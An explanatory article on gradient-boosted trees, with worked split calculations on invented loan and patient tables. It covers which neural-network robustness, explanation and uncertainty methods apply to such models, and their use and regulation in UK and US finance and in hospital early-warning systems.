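# Gradient-boosted trees in healthcare and finance, and how far neural-network safety methods apply to them

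## How boosted trees differ from neural networks

Gradient-boosted trees are machine-learning models that predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will default or a patient will return to hospital, by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Training builds the trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the error the earlier ones left. Jerome Friedman gave the method its general form in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001). Most users today rely on one of three open-source packages: XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost.

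Banks and hospitals use boosted trees to make many predictions from tables of records. But researchers developed most methods for improving robustness, explainability, privacy and uncertainty estimates in machine learning with neural networks in mind, and many of those methods depend on parts of a network that a tree model does not have. Working out which methods apply to boosted trees takes some knowledge of how the trees work.

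### Loans and patients in a table

Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns, and the columns differ in kind and scale. In a lender's table, each row is a loan and each column (a "feature" in machine learning) records one fact about it. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US nonprofit FinRegLab drew up with a group of banks, lists the usual ingredients of a credit score: payment history, the share of available credit already in use, length of credit history, the mix of accounts, and recently opened accounts. The running example here is a set of six invented loans. The debt ratio is the applicant's monthly debt payments divided by monthly income.

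| Applicant | Debt ratio | Income ($) | Years of credit history | Purpose | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 41,000 | 14 | car | no |
| B | 0.22 | 88,000 | 3 | home repair | no |
| C | 0.31 | 35,000 | 9 | debt consolidation | no |
| D | 0.39 | 52,000 | 21 | car | yes |
| E | 0.46 | 67,000 | blank | debt consolidation | no |
| F | 0.58 | 29,000 | 6 | home repair | yes |

A hospital's table has the same shape. These three patients are also invented.

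| Patient | Age | Systolic blood pressure | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Diabetes | Ward | Readmitted within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 148 | 1.9 | yes | cardiology | yes |
| 2 | 34 | 117 | blank | no | surgery | no |
| 3 | 58 | 131 | 1.0 | no | surgery | no |

A creatinine level in a patient's record is not related to the column beside it in the way that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are related. The columns have unrelated units, some hold categories with no order, and a blank may be informative, since a doctor who saw no reason for concern may not have ordered the test. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) limited their benchmark to datasets whose columns describe different kinds of things, which excluded images and data from banks of identical sensors.

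### A single decision tree

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, each on one column of the data. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, gives an example from a simulated bank. The first test is whether the applicant already has a loan with the bank, and a yes means refusal. For everyone else, an account balance below 10,354.5 also means refusal. The remaining applicants get credit if they are older than 26.5. Every path ends in a leaf, which gives one fixed value to every row that reaches it.

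The program chooses its tests from the data. *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the Python library scikit-learn, describes the default method as an exhaustive search. The program tries every column and every threshold halfway between two neighbouring values, and keeps the test that leaves the two groups most uniform. It then repeats the search inside each group until a stopping rule applies. On the loan table, the best test is whether the debt ratio is below 0.35. All three applicants below it repaid, and two of the three above it defaulted. A tree that stopped there would predict a default probability of 0 for the first group and 2/3 for the second.

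Those numbers are overconfident because each is based on only three people, and they illustrate the problem with single trees. A deep tree can fit noise, even in individual rows. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a small change in the data may also produce a completely different tree. The search is also greedy, which means it picks the best test at each step without looking ahead. It works this way because finding the best whole tree is NP-complete, and no fast general algorithm is known for problems of that kind.

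A threshold test in a tree depends only on the order of the values in a column, so expressing income in thousands, or taking its logarithm, does not change how the tree can group the training rows. Friedman noted that extreme input values do not harm trees for the same reason.

### Boosting

Boosting adds up the outputs of small trees. The running total for a row is its score, F, which can be any number. For a yes-or-no outcome, the logistic function turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−F)), so a score of 0 means a probability of 0.5.

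Ordinary gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time, in the direction that most reduces a loss, the number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Friedman made the method general by adjusting the score of each training row instead. For every row, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score shows which way the score should move and how strongly. Six applicants yield six such numbers, which give no correction for a seventh applicant because they exist only for the training rows. Friedman therefore fitted a small tree to these numbers. The tree gives a correction for any row, and adding it to the model amounts to one step of gradient descent in the space of functions. With squared-error loss, each tree predicts the residuals, the differences between the true values and the current predictions.

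Training never changes a tree once it has been added. In each round, the algorithm recomputes the gradients from the current scores, grows one tree, shrinks its leaf values by a factor called the learning rate, and adds it to the model.

Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, built the package of that name on a refinement that also uses the second derivative of the loss. For row i, let g be the first derivative of the loss with respect to the row's score and h the second. With the usual logistic loss, and y equal to 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, these are

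g = p − y and h = p(1 − p).

The second derivative measures how quickly the gradient itself changes, and so how far a step can safely go. Suppose that a new tree gives the value w to all the rows in one leaf. To second order, the loss on those rows changes by Gw + ½Hw², where G is the sum of g over the rows in the leaf and H is the sum of h. Chen and Guestrin add two penalties: ½λw², which discourages large leaf values, and γ, a fixed charge for every leaf. Setting the derivative of Gw + ½(H + λ)w² to zero gives the best leaf value,

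w = −G/(H + λ),

and putting that back in gives the leaf's contribution to the objective, −½G²/(H + λ) + γ. A split is worth making if two leaves do better than one. Its gain is therefore

½[G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ,

where the subscripts L and R mark the sums over the rows that go left and right, and G and H without subscripts are the sums over all the rows before the split. The remaining γ is the price of the one extra leaf.

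### One split by hand

The six applicants all start at a probability of 0.5, with λ = 1 and γ = 0. Each applicant who repaid has g = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and each who defaulted has g = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Everyone has h = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Now split at a debt ratio of 0.35. On the left are three applicants who repaid, so G_L = 1.5 and H_L = 0.75, and the leaf value is −1.5/1.75 = −0.857. On the right are two defaults and one repayment, so G_R = −0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5 and H_R = 0.75, and the leaf value is 0.5/1.75 = +0.286. For all six together G = 1 and H = 1.5. The gain is

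½[2.25/1.75 + 0.25/1.75 − 1/2.5] = ½[1.286 + 0.143 − 0.4] = 0.514.

A program that works through the column in sorted order gets the gain of every other threshold from the same running sums.

| Threshold on debt ratio | Rows left / right | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 1 / 5 | −0.044 |
| 0.265 | 2 / 4 | 0.133 |
| 0.35 | 3 / 3 | 0.514 |
| 0.425 | 4 / 2 | 0.050 |
| 0.52 | 5 / 1 | 0.400 |

No split on income, credit history or purpose does better than 0.400, so the split at 0.35 is chosen. With a learning rate of 0.3, the scores move from 0 to −0.257 on the left and +0.086 on the right, and the probabilities move from 0.5 to 0.436 and 0.521. These are far from the single tree's 0 and 2/3 because the penalty λ pulled both leaf values towards zero and the learning rate then cut them by 70 per cent. The penalty has the strongest effect in leaves with few rows.

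The next round starts from the new probabilities. Each applicant on the left now has a gradient of 0.436 instead of 0.5, because the model's prediction is slightly closer to the actual outcome. The best split is again at 0.35, with a gain of 0.394, and a second tree with that one split moves the probabilities to 0.382 and 0.540. A few hundred rounds on real data, with several tests per tree, produce a working credit model.

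This example uses XGBoost's default values for λ, γ and the learning rate, but XGBoost would not reproduce it with all its settings at their defaults. By default, the h values on each side of a split must add up to at least 1. Here each side reaches only 0.75, so XGBoost would not make the split unless the user lowered that minimum. At a probability of 0.5, the rule requires at least four rows on each side, which is a sensible precaution against leaves this small. Current versions also estimate the starting probability from the data for many tasks, unless the user sets it to 0.5.

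A smaller learning rate requires more trees but usually improves accuracy. Friedman tested this with least-squares boosting on 5,000 simulated rows, measuring each model's error relative to that of the best constant prediction. Without shrinkage (a learning rate of 1), the lowest error was 0.48, reached after 15 trees. With a learning rate of 0.06, it was 0.32, reached after 326 trees. Halving the rate to 0.03 required 855 trees and brought no further improvement. Friedman called the reason shrinkage works a mystery. In practice, the modeller picks a small rate and uses held-out data to decide how many trees to keep.

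### What the three packages add

All three packages run this same loop, and they differ mainly in speed and in how they handle awkward columns.

Chen and Guestrin designed XGBoost to handle missing values directly. For each candidate test, the program tries sending the rows with a missing value left, then right, and stores whichever direction gives the larger gain. This means nobody has to make up a number for Applicant E, who has no entry for credit history. The package caught on quickly. Their paper reports that of 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015, 17 used XGBoost and 11 used deep neural networks, with some using both.

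*LightGBM* (Ke, Meng and colleagues, 2017) aims to make training faster. It builds histograms by sorting each column's values into a limited number of bins, and considers thresholds only between bins. (XGBoost now does the same by default, with up to 256 bins.) LightGBM also trains on fewer rows. It keeps every row with a large gradient, which the model still gets wrong, then samples a fraction of the rest and gives the sampled rows extra weight to compensate. Finally, it merges columns that are almost never non-zero together, such as the many yes-or-no columns created by encoding a category. On several public datasets, training ran up to about 20 times faster with almost the same accuracy.

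CatBoost is designed to keep a row's own outcome from leaking into its inputs. A common way to handle a column with many categories, such as the applicant's employer, is to replace each category with the average outcome of the rows in it. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017) show in *CatBoost* how badly this can fail. Suppose that every row has its own category and that outcomes are coin flips. Each category's average is then little more than the row's own outcome, so a single split classifies every training row perfectly, but accuracy on new rows is 50 per cent. To avoid this, CatBoost shuffles the rows and computes each row's average only from rows that come earlier in the shuffle.

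Prokhorenkova and colleagues found the same fault in boosting, where the gradient for each row comes from a model already trained on that row's outcome. In a toy problem with two yes-or-no columns and two one-split trees, they proved that using the same n rows for both trees biases the result by an amount proportional to 1/(n − 1). Their remedy, ordered boosting, computes each row's gradient from a model trained only on earlier rows, and CatBoost implements an approximation of it that needs less computation. A bias of that form is negligible for a bank with a million loans but could matter for a hospital with a few hundred patients, though the proof covers only the toy problem.

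### A neural network, for comparison

A neural network converts the same row of the table into numbers on comparable scales and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes many different weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The outputs of the intermediate layers are the row's hidden representation, which FinRegLab describes as "latent features" that stand for complex interactions among the inputs. The last layer turns this representation into a score. The architecture fixes the number of weights before training begins. Because every operation has a derivative (at all but isolated points), backpropagation can compute how the loss would change for a tiny change in any weight, and training repeatedly makes small adjustments to all the weights together. The same derivatives extend back to the input, so anyone with access to the network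 can also compute how its output would respond to a slightly higher income or a slightly lower blood pressure.

### What a finished tree model looks like

A boosted model divides the space of possible inputs into boxes and assigns one number to each. The thresholds in a single tree set the edges of its boxes. A second tree adds more edges, and the sum of the two trees' outputs is constant within each resulting box. Hundreds of trees create many small boxes, so the output can follow a curve closely, but it always changes in steps. Friedman expected these steps to be a handicap where the true relation is smooth.

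The output of a boosted-tree model is constant beyond its outermost thresholds. In the worked example, an applicant with a debt ratio of 5.8 gets the same probability as applicant F at 0.58. This can be a fault, since the first applicant owes nearly six times their income every month and the prediction doesn't reflect that. It can also be a safeguard, because a model that cannot extrapolate cannot predict a negative age or a rating of six stars out of five, as Olivier (2018) points out in *Difference between linear model and tree-based regressor?*, a post on the scikit-learn mailing list. A neural network will usually continue some trend beyond its data, whether or not the trend is right.

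The steps also leave the model without a useful input gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in an input. The gradient is zero inside a box and undefined on an edge. For example, raising applicant A's debt ratio from 0.12 to 0.34 does not change the predicted probability of default. Raising it from 0.34 to 0.36 increases that probability from 0.436 to 0.521, a jump that the gradient at 0.34 does not reveal.

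Boosted trees also have no hidden representation. The model only assigns each row to one leaf in each tree and adds up the leaf values. The nearest equivalent to a hidden representation is the list of leaves the row reached. This list can help in judging which rows the model treats alike, but the leaf numbers are labels with no built-in distances, so leaf 12 is no closer to leaf 13 than to leaf 40.

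A tree model also has no fixed vector of continuous parameters. Chen and Guestrin write that the model "includes functions as parameters", so the usual optimisation methods do not apply. Many training decisions are discrete, such as which column to test, where to split it and when to stop. The number of leaves also depends on the data, so it is not known in advance. At XGBoost's default maximum depth of six tests, one tree can have up to 64 leaves, and a model of 500 trees up to 32,000. Removing one loan from the training table may move a split near the top of a tree, which may change everything below it and every later tree.

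The leaf values, however, are ordinary numbers, so the loss has derivatives with respect to them if the structure of the trees is held fixed. XGBoost includes a mode that recomputes the leaf values on new data without changing the tests. Some tree versions of neural-network methods rely on holding the structure fixed, which is only as good as the assumption that the structure would not have changed.

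Boosting still uses gradients. In every round, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score on each row. This gradient exists because the loss is a smooth function of the score, even if the score itself jumps as the inputs change. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains that the tree-growing code needs only g and h, the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the score, so it can optimise any loss that supplies them. A bank can therefore often add a new penalty to its training objective with a few lines of code, provided that the penalty is a function of the scores.

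Standard XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost do not use parameter gradients, but trees can be trained with them. Marton trains trees with hard thresholds by gradient descent, using a stand-in derivative where the true one is missing.

### Sorting safety methods by what they need

Because of these differences, a practical way to predict whether a method built for neural networks will work on trees is to check what it needs from the model. Some methods need several things, but most rely on one.

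| What the method needs | Example | What a boosted tree model offers |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | Altering an input step by step in the direction that most raises the loss, to test robustness | Zero or undefined |
| Parameter gradients | Influence functions, which estimate how one training row affected a prediction | Leaf values only, with the structure frozen |
| Hidden representations | Flagging an unfamiliar input by its distance from the training data inside the network | None; leaf membership is a rough substitute |
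| Random variation in the weights | Training several networks from different random starting weights and treating their disagreement as uncertainty | No weights; randomness has to come from the rows, columns or trees |
| Outputs only | Searching for a changed decision by querying the model repeatedly | Everything the method needs |

The clearest difference is in input gradients. A standard robustness test for a neural network follows the input gradient to find an adversarial example, an input altered slightly and deliberately so that the model's decision changes. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) observes that such methods do not apply to trees, whose outputs are step functions. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (Castiglione, Ding and colleagues, 2022) calls this mismatch a crucial gap between research and practice, since industry uses tree models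 widely and most robustness tests cannot handle them. Its method builds a copy of the model in which a smooth ramp replaces each threshold, then follows the copy's gradient. A temperature setting controls how steep the ramps are, and so how closely the copy matches the original.

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that small changes to the input easily fool tree models too. A tree model's zero gradient only blocks searches for those changes that rely on gradients, so a bank that ran a gradient-based test on its credit model and found nothing would still not know whether small changes could fool it.

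Other methods use gradients with respect to a network's parameters. An influence function, for example, estimates how the network's weights would change if one training row counted slightly less, and how that change would affect a prediction. The calculation assumes that the weights change smoothly. For trees, it can account for changes in the leaf values but has to treat the splits as fixed.

Safety methods that read hidden representations are the hardest to apply to boosted trees. To check whether a patient is unlike those in the training data, a hospital using a neural network can measure distance in the network's learned representation. A hospital using trees has to either measure distance in the original columns, which requires someone to decide how many years of age equal one unit of creatinine, or settle for comparing which leaves the patients fall into.

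Neural networks that start from different random weights end up as different models, and the spread of their predictions is an easy way to estimate uncertainty. Boosting starts from a constant rather than random weights. By default, XGBoost also uses every row and column for every tree, so repeated training runs have no sampling differences and their agreement does not measure uncertainty. Variation between runs has to come from random subsets of rows or columns, which XGBoost supports, or from an option that randomly leaves out some of the earlier trees during training.

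The remaining methods are model-agnostic: they need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any kind of model. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) tests robustness using only the model's final decisions. Its evaluation included a random forest, which also combines many decision trees but does not train them by boosting. Many methods for explaining decisions are also model-agnostic, including the general form of Shapley values, which divide one prediction among the input features.

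Some methods that observe only outputs still fail on tree models because they use those outputs to estimate an input gradient, changing each column a tiny amount and recording how the score responds. On a tree model this estimate is zero almost everywhere, just as a directly computed gradient would be. *HopSkipJumpAttack* avoids this by working close to the decision boundary, where it samples points at some distance around an input and records which side of the boundary each one falls on. A "model-agnostic" method will therefore run on a tree model, but whether its results are meaningful depends on how large its steps are compared with the boxes.

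Safety methods designed specifically for language models and agents do not apply to boosted trees. Refusal training, for example, teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. A boosted credit model takes a row of numbers and categories and returns a score. It receives no requests to decline, and it does not produce text or carry out actions.

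## Where banks and hospitals use boosted trees, and their practical reasons

### How common they are in finance

In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British financial firms, surveyed 118 firms about their use of AI. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, at 32 per cent of reported use cases, according to the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Transformers, the neural networks behind language models, came second with 10 per cent, followed closely by random forests and single decision trees.

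The survey counted use cases rather than decisions or money, so a model that scores every credit-card application at a large bank counts the same as one that sorts requests to the IT help desk. Firms also rated each use case by materiality, meaning its effect on the business and its customers. They rated 62 per cent low, 22 per cent medium and 16 per cent high, with high ratings most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking. But the Bank of England does not report these ratings separately for boosted trees, so the 32 per cent could be mostly important systems or mostly minor ones.

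The figures for model types are also rough. In the same survey, foundation models made up 17 per cent of use cases and transformers only 10 per cent, even though nearly all foundation models (large pretrained models) are transformers. Some firms may have put foundation models under a separate heading for third-party or proprietary models.

A fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), was published on 26 October 2026 and showed a different mix of systems. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, 86 per cent of them used AI, and generative AI made up 56 per cent of all reported systems. That leaves at most 44 per cent for boosted trees and all other models combined.

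The share of boosted trees can fall without firms retiring any of their tree models. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that high-materiality systems fell from 16 to about 7 per cent of the total even though their number rose, so the total must have more than doubled. There would then be at least about as many non-generative systems as there were systems of all kinds reported in 2024. If firms had kept every boosted model from 2024 and added none, the share of boosted trees would have dropped from 32 to 14 per cent or less. These are only rough bounds, because more firms answered in 2026 and the regulators warned against direct comparison. The totals also depend heavily on a few respondents, since ten firms accounted for 43 per cent of all systems (Wraight, 2026).

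US lenders have used machine learning to detect fraud for decades, but banks have been slower to use it to decide who gets a loan. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, is still widely used for those decisions. FinRegLab reports that lenders that have moved on from it often choose tree models. It also reports that neural networks are common in fraud detection and that some lenders use them for underwriting. FinRegLab's account draws on discussions with Citibank, Fifth Third Bank, JP Morgan Chase and Synchrony, so it is better evidence about large banks that build their own models than about small lenders that buy them.

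### Hospital systems

eCART is a hospital product that uses boosted trees to estimate the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will soon die or need intensive care. It calculates this early warning score from vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details in the electronic record. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) describes the current version as a gradient-boosted model. Its developers built it with data on all adult ward patients at seven hospitals from 2008 to 2022.

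The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared eCARTv5 on 21 June 2024 as a class II device, its middle tier of risk, according to a copy of the agency's records at Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy. AgileMD, the product's maker, says the clearance was based on data from nearly two million hospitalisations at 21 hospitals. This type of clearance means that the FDA found the product substantially equivalent to one already on the market, not that it judged trees to be the right model.

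Nurses and doctors see a score from 0 to 100 instead of the trees' raw output. The scale is based on specificity, the share of cases without deterioration that fall below a given threshold. Innolitics lists the default thresholds as 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk. If the score equals the specificity in per cent, about 7 per cent of readings from patients who stay stable would reach the moderate level, and about 3 per cent would reach the high level. The display also shows the odds of deterioration within 24 hours that the developers observed at each score.

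Boosted trees are far from universal in hospitals. Most early warning scores in use were developed with logistic regression, according to *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, and some hospitals use point-based scores that a nurse can add up by hand. Others use neural networks.

| System | What it predicts | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | Death or transfer to intensive care | Gradient-boosted trees |
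| National Early Warning Score (UK) | Deterioration | Points for each vital sign |
| LACE index | Death or readmission within 30 days | Points derived from logistic regression |
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | Sepsis | Logistic regression |
| Sepsis Watch (Duke University) | Sepsis | Recurrent neural network |
| COMPOSER (UC San Diego) | Sepsis | Feedforward neural network |

The table lists well-known examples, not a representative sample, so it can't be used to estimate market share. Sepsis Watch and COMPOSER show that a hospital can routinely use a neural network on the same kind of records.

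### Less work on the data

Traditional credit modelling involves a lot of manual work. Developers using logistic regression try to pick inputs that are not strongly correlated, because correlation makes it unclear how much each input contributed to a prediction. This is difficult in lending, where a person's highest limits on bank cards, store cards and revolving accounts tend to move together. Developers may also divide applicants into segments and build a separate scorecard for each. According to FinRegLab, most such models have fewer than a dozen segments, because exploring them by hand is slow and error-prone.

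A tree splits the data into segments as it grows. For example, FinRegLab says a recent missed payment may be a much weaker sign of trouble on a card that the customer rarely uses. A tree can test how often the customer uses the card and then give the missed payment a different weight in each branch. In a logistic regression, the modeler has to think of this combination and add a column for it. Correlated inputs are also less of a problem for prediction with trees, because different branches can use different inputs, although the correlation still makes it harder to tell which input mattered.

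Trees don't need rescaled columns either, but FinRegLab still recommends removing columns that hardly vary or are mostly blank, and investigating outliers. A more serious problem for lenders is that fewer than 10 per cent of borrowers fall behind, and lenders know the outcomes only of loans they granted. The applicants they rejected are therefore missing from the data, whichever algorithm they use.

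### Blank entries

The loan table illustrates how XGBoost handles missing values. Applicant E has no entry for years of credit history. Suppose XGBoost considers splitting that column at 17.5 years, with the same settings as before and every applicant starting at a probability of 0.5. Applicants A, B, C and F fall on the left, and D, who defaulted, falls on the right.

If E goes left, the gain is

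½[1.5²/2.25 + (−0.5)²/1.25 − 1/2.5] = 0.400.

If E goes right, E's repayment cancels D's default, and the gain is

½[1²/2 + 0 − 1/2.5] = 0.050.

The program therefore stores "left" as the direction for blanks at this split. It will send any future applicant with no recorded history the same way as someone with less than 17.5 years. Each split has its own stored direction, so a blank may count as a low value in one part of a tree and a high value in another.

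Storing a direction for missing values lets the model use whether an entry is blank. Networks and logistic regression usually need the blanks filled in, plus an extra column marking which values were missing. With that column they can learn from blanks too, so the advantage of trees is mainly convenience.

This convenience carries a risk because the stored direction reflects why entries were blank in the training data. If doctors did not order the creatinine test for patients who looked well, the model may learn to treat a blank as a good sign. A laboratory system failure would then make very sick patients look safer, and the model would raise no error because it accepts blanks by design. If a column had no blanks in training, the program cannot learn a direction for it, so blanks in live use follow an arbitrary default.

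### Speed on ordinary processors

A computer scoring one applicant with 500 trees of six levels makes at most 3,000 comparisons and adds 500 numbers. A modest neural network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units needs about 91,000 multiplications. An ordinary processor can do either in well under a millisecond, so prediction speed is a weak reason to choose boosted trees over a small network. Speed matters more when the alternative is a large pretrained network, or when a hospital rescores every patient whenever a new reading arrives.

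Training speed matters more to the people who build the models. With histograms, the program makes one pass through the rows for each level of a tree, adding every row's gradients to a bin in each column. A million loans with 100 columns require about 100 million additions per level, which a multi-core processor handles in seconds at most, without a graphics processor. Modellers train many versions to choose the depth, learning rate and number of trees, so faster training lets them try more combinations.

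The speed of boosted trees is an advantage mainly over neural networks. They are slower than logistic regression and harder to tune. FinRegLab lists two related drawbacks of non-linear machine learning in general: it requires heavy computation, especially on large datasets, and a knowledgeable developer to do the tuning.

### Forcing risk to rise with debt

A lender usually wants predicted risk to rise, or at least not fall, as an applicant's debts grow. Chance patterns in the data can lead a model to break this rule. In the loan table, D defaulted with a debt ratio of 0.39, E repaid at 0.46 and F defaulted at 0.58. After the split at 0.35 puts all three in the right-hand branch, the program may search for another split on debt ratio.

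| Further split at | Leaf value below | Leaf value above | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.425 | +0.4 (D) | 0 (E, F) | 0.029 |
| 0.52 | 0 (D, E) | +0.4 (F) | 0.029 |

Splits at 0.425 and 0.52 give equal gains, but the one at 0.425 would assign lower risk to applicants who owe more. If the modeller has placed a monotonic constraint on the column, the program discards that split and uses the one at 0.52.

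Checking each split separately would not be enough, because a later split on income in the left branch could produce a leaf with a higher value than an applicant with the same income and more debt would get on the right. XGBoost prevents this by limiting the values of all later leaves. After the split at 0.35, where the two leaf values are −0.857 and +0.286, it uses their midpoint, −0.286, as the maximum for later leaves on the left and the minimum for those on the right. Each tree's output therefore never falls as the debt ratio rises, and neither does the sum of the trees.

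The result is a guarantee for every possible applicant, which testing on sample applicants could not provide, but it holds only if the other columns stay fixed. When an applicant's income falls, their debt ratio usually rises too, and the constraint on one column does not determine how the score changes when both move. The guarantee also doesn't cover blank entries, because they have no place in the order. Someone with heavy debts could get a better score by leaving the entry blank, unless the lender refuses incomplete applications.

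Some true relations also change direction. FinRegLab points out that customers who use an average share of their available credit may be safer than both those who hardly use it and those close to the limit. A monotonic constraint on that column would erase the pattern. In a hospital, very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, so a monotonic constraint there would be a mistake. FinRegLab describes lenders that make monotonic relations the rule and allow exceptions where the evidence is strong and the reason is intuitive.

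Developers can also build this guarantee into a neural network, for instance by keeping certain weights from going negative. With the common tree packages, it takes only one setting per column.

### How banks choose between trees and networks

Banks weigh predictive accuracy, how easily they can explain a model, and what their staff already know, according to FinRegLab. Staff knowledge matters a lot because independent reviewers have to challenge the model, operations teams have to run it, and someone has to notice when it goes wrong. Familiarity with machine learning varies widely between lenders and among regulators' staff. A bank whose reviewers have already examined several boosted models can expect fewer surprises from the next one.

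FinRegLab warns that how easy a tree model is to explain depends on how the developer sets it up. Trees have a reputation for being easier to explain than neural networks because each test is an if-then rule, and a reviewer can read a six-level tree in a minute or two. But XGBoost can add up thousands of trees to reach one prediction. Nobody can read 1,000 trees and work out their combined effect, and each leaf value makes sense only in relation to all the earlier trees.

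The depth of the trees has a large effect on how easy a boosted model is to inspect. If each tree contains a single test, the model is a sum of separate curves, one per column, and a reviewer can plot them all. Trees with two levels allow pairs of columns to interact. At six levels, a single path can combine six columns, and plots of one column at a time may mislead. The difference in ease of inspection between shallow and deep boosted models may therefore be larger than the general difference between trees and networks. Developers can simplify a network in a similar way, by limiting its layers or the number of inputs that feed into any hidden feature.

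Some vendors and lenders severely restrict model complexity as a policy. Others train models with and without each restriction and measure the difference in accuracy. FinRegLab reports that most combine some limits with separate tools that explain the finished model. Some nonbank lenders use thousands of inputs. Banks tend to prefer fewer, partly because each extra input needs quality checks for as long as the model is in use.

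For underwriting, neural networks appeal most to lenders with very large and varied data. FinRegLab also suggests that networks may adapt better after an economic shock such as the start of the pandemic, though it gives no test results for this. Banks seldom use generative models, or models that keep learning after release, to decide on loans because they doubt they could control the risks.

### What US guidance asks of a boosted model

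US banks manage these decisions through model risk management, the process by which they validate, approve and monitor models. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced the main guidance on this process, a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

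The guidance covers boosted credit models. It applies to complex quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, and it explicitly includes AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving", and expect banks to work out suitable controls for those themselves. Ordinary neural networks for credit scoring are covered on the same terms as tree models, so the guidance gives banks no direct reason to prefer either.

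How much checking a model needs depends on its materiality, meaning the size of the business it affects and its purpose. Complexity adds to what the agencies call inherent risk. For an important lending model, the work they describe would be roughly as follows.

The developers state what the model is for and test it on loans it has not seen, including loans from a later period. Validators then check whether the design is sound. This used to be awkward for machine learning, since no economic theory explains why a tree splits at 0.35 rather than 0.36. The Federal Reserve accepts that for some models it may be more practical to use measures of interpretability or compare the results with another model's. For example, a bank could compare its boosted trees with its old logistic regression and review the applicants whose scores differ most.

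Once loans mature, the bank compares predicted with actual defaults. It keeps watching for changes in customers, products or the economy, and adjusts or rebuilds the model if performance slips. Experts with enough independence and standing to force changes should challenge the work throughout. The bank normally validates a model before first using it, but if the need is urgent, it may start earlier as long as it limits the model's use or monitors it closely. The same principles apply to vendors' models, even when the code is secret.

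Almost all of this requires only the model's inputs, outputs and documentation, so banks can use the routines they developed for logistic regression on boosted trees with modest changes. They could use them on neural networks too. Trees have the advantage of accumulated practice, such as reports and test thresholds that a bank has already used on similar models.

The Federal Reserve states that the guidance on model risk sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it. Supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Binding duties come mainly from the statutes that require a lender to give reasons when it turns down an applicant.

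The guidance doesn't require banks to use trees instead of networks, cap tree depth, or constrain the model so that a higher debt ratio never lowers predicted risk. A bank that makes these choices is using its own judgement about how best to satisfy reviewers and regulators. FinRegLab found a range of practices among lenders under the same federal rules, which is good evidence that firms interpret the expectations differently. Some of the banks' caution is probably sensible, but a bank is mistaken if it rejects a network because it believes "the regulator requires trees".

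### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes binding duties and classifies AI systems as high-risk according to their use. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud, and so are systems that triage emergency patients. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the EU's device rules require an outside body to assess it.

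Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality and relevance of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and allow for human oversight. The systems must also have a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. Before first using a high-risk credit-scoring system, a lender must assess its effect on fundamental rights. These duties are the same for boosted trees and neural networks, and the Act does not require monotonic constraints or any particular method of explanation.

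Under the Act as adopted, these duties start on 2 August 2026 for credit scoring and emergency triage, and on 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the first group and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. The original dates stand unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt the proposal.

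## Accuracy compared with neural networks

In most large comparisons up to about 2023, boosted trees were at least as accurate as neural networks on tabular data. Networks pretrained on artificial tables have since overtaken tuned trees on the main public benchmarks. They still tend to do worse than trees when the training table has more than about 100,000 rows, or when the model has to predict for a hospital, customer or other group that was missing from its training data. Both situations are common in banks and hospitals.

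### Comparisons from 2021 to 2023

By 2021, several research groups had reported networks that beat boosted trees. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2021), in *Tabular Data*, compared four of these networks with XGBoost on 11 datasets, most of them from the papers that introduced the networks. Each network tended to do well on the datasets its inventors had chosen. On the others, XGBoost usually did better, and it needed less tuning (trying out different settings). Averaging XGBoost's predictions with the networks' worked better still.

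Grinsztajn and colleagues set rules for which datasets to include, which left less room for cherry-picking. They used 45 datasets, cut most of them to about 10,000 training rows, and gave every model about 400 tuning runs per dataset. The tree models outperformed the networks at every number of tuning runs, so a lack of tuning does not explain the networks' weaker results.

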